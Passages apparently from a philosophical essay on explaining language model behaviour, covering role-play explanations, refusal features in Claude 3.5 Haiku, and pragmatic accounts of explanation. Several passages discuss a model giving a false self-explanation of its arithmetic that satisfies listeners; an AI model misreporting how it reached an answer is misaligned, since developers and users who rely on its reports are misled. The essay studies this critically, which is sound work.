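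Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their view with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a model claims to have thought of an object that is not alive and is smaller than a shoebox. When the player gives up, the model names a pencil. If we rerun only this last step, it may name a coin. A person who had chosen a pencil at the start wouldn't do this. So it would be wrong to explain the model's earlier answers by saying it was thinking of a pencil. It was playing someone who was thinking of an object, and its answers only had to be consistent with one another.

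Sometimes researchers can connect a role with a mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a text about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it wrote that he plays pickleball. As a chat assistant, it said that it couldn't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found features that promote such refusals. The assistant chat format activates these features by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated features for known answers, the assistant named a sport for Batkin. So the explanation that the model declines because it is playing a careful assistant is partly right about what the refusal depends on. But the interventions had to be unusually strong, and some didn't work as expected, so other mechanisms are probably involved.

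A role-play explanation has to be right about how the model's output depends on the role, but the salesman or the careful assistant doesn't have to exist. Bokulich's main requirement for explanatory fictions is also that they get this kind of dependence right.

The same assistant could pass all these tests by following the price, changing its recommendation when the shop gives it a different role, and containing a state that represents the more expensive sale. But passing one test is not evidence that it would pass the others, so someone who says that a model "wants" something should say which of these predictions they mean.

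### When a false report satisfies everyone

On a purely listener-centred account, an explanation would be good to the extent that it suits and satisfies its audience. The model's story about carrying the 1 would then be an excellent explanation of how it added 36 and 59, because it is short and uses terms that everyone learned at school. The true explanation, which involves approximate and exact paths, is stranger and harder to follow, so a listener may well feel that they understand more after hearing the false one.

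According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, several studies have found that people are often persuaded by a model's self-explanations even when its answer is wrong. They add that how plausible an explanation seems depends on expertise, since a doctor may notice bad reasoning that sounds impressive to a patient. On a purely listener-centred account, the explanation would be good for the patient and bad for the doctor, and neither of them would be mistaken.

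Defenders of pragmatic accounts have better options. Van Fraassen requires a direct answer to be true, and the researchers asked what happened in the model, so the model's account of the school method is a false answer to their question. A pupil who asks why 36 + 59 is 95 is asking about arithmetic, and the same words give her a true and useful answer.

De Regt, who treats understanding as a skill, could reply that someone who believes the school story lacks part of that skill, because she would wrongly predict 82 if researchers interfered with the exact path. Mayne and colleagues apply a similar test to behaviour in their experiments, judging an explanation by whether it helps its audience predict correctly. Their test doesn't detect every false report. Observers already expect a model to add small numbers correctly, so the school story wouldn't change the accuracy of their ordinary predictions.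 Only someone who asks about interference would discover that the story is false.

A defender could also say that a self-explanation may be useful as an argument, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a model could present a doctor with the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. But they also say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is true for a developer who relies on the explanation to repair the model. The doctor can act safely if she treats the model's reasons as claims about the patient and checks them herself, which she can do without knowing how the model produced them.
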